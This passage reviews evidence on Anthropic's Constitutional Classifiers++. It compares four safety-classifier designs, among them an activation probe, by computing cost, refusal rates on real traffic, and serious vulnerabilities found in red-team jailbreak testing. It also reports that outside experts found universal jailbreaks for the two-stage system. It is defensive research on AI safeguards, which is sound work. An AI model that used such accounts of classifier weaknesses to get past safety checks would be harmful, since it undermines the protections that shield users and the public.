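*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later systems. The exchange classifier judges the response together with the prompt. The two-stage system runs one classifier on everything and a second, which uses more compute, only on suspicious conversations. The production system also has two stages, but its first is a probe on the protected model's activations. People searched each system for serious vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

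| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system refused 0.05% of requests when it ran in the background on real Claude traffic for a month. Nearly all requests are benign, so the false positive rate can't be much higher. The developers compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but the two figures come from different classifiers and thresholds. The older design in the table refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller.

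For the first three systems in the table, Anthropic set the main classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and the systems refused less than 0.1% of Anthropic's own traffic. This fits Tehabsim and colleagues' evidence for setting thresholds on real conversations, although the two studies tested very different classifiers.

The evidence on robustness is less certain than the ranking suggests. Testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older system's rate, but that difference could be luck. The prizes, questions and protected models also changed between some of the tests.

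A separate comparison used about 7,000 saved exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data. A weighted average of the scores from a probe and a small fine-tuned classifier let fewer attacks through than either alone, apparently because the two tended to make different errors. The developers chose the weights using the same test data, but equal weights worked almost as well. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did.

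Anthropic ran these comparisons on its own systems. It also had the UK's AI Security Institute, the American counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI attack various versions, but the counts in the table come from Anthropic's testing programme. Expert attackers outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.
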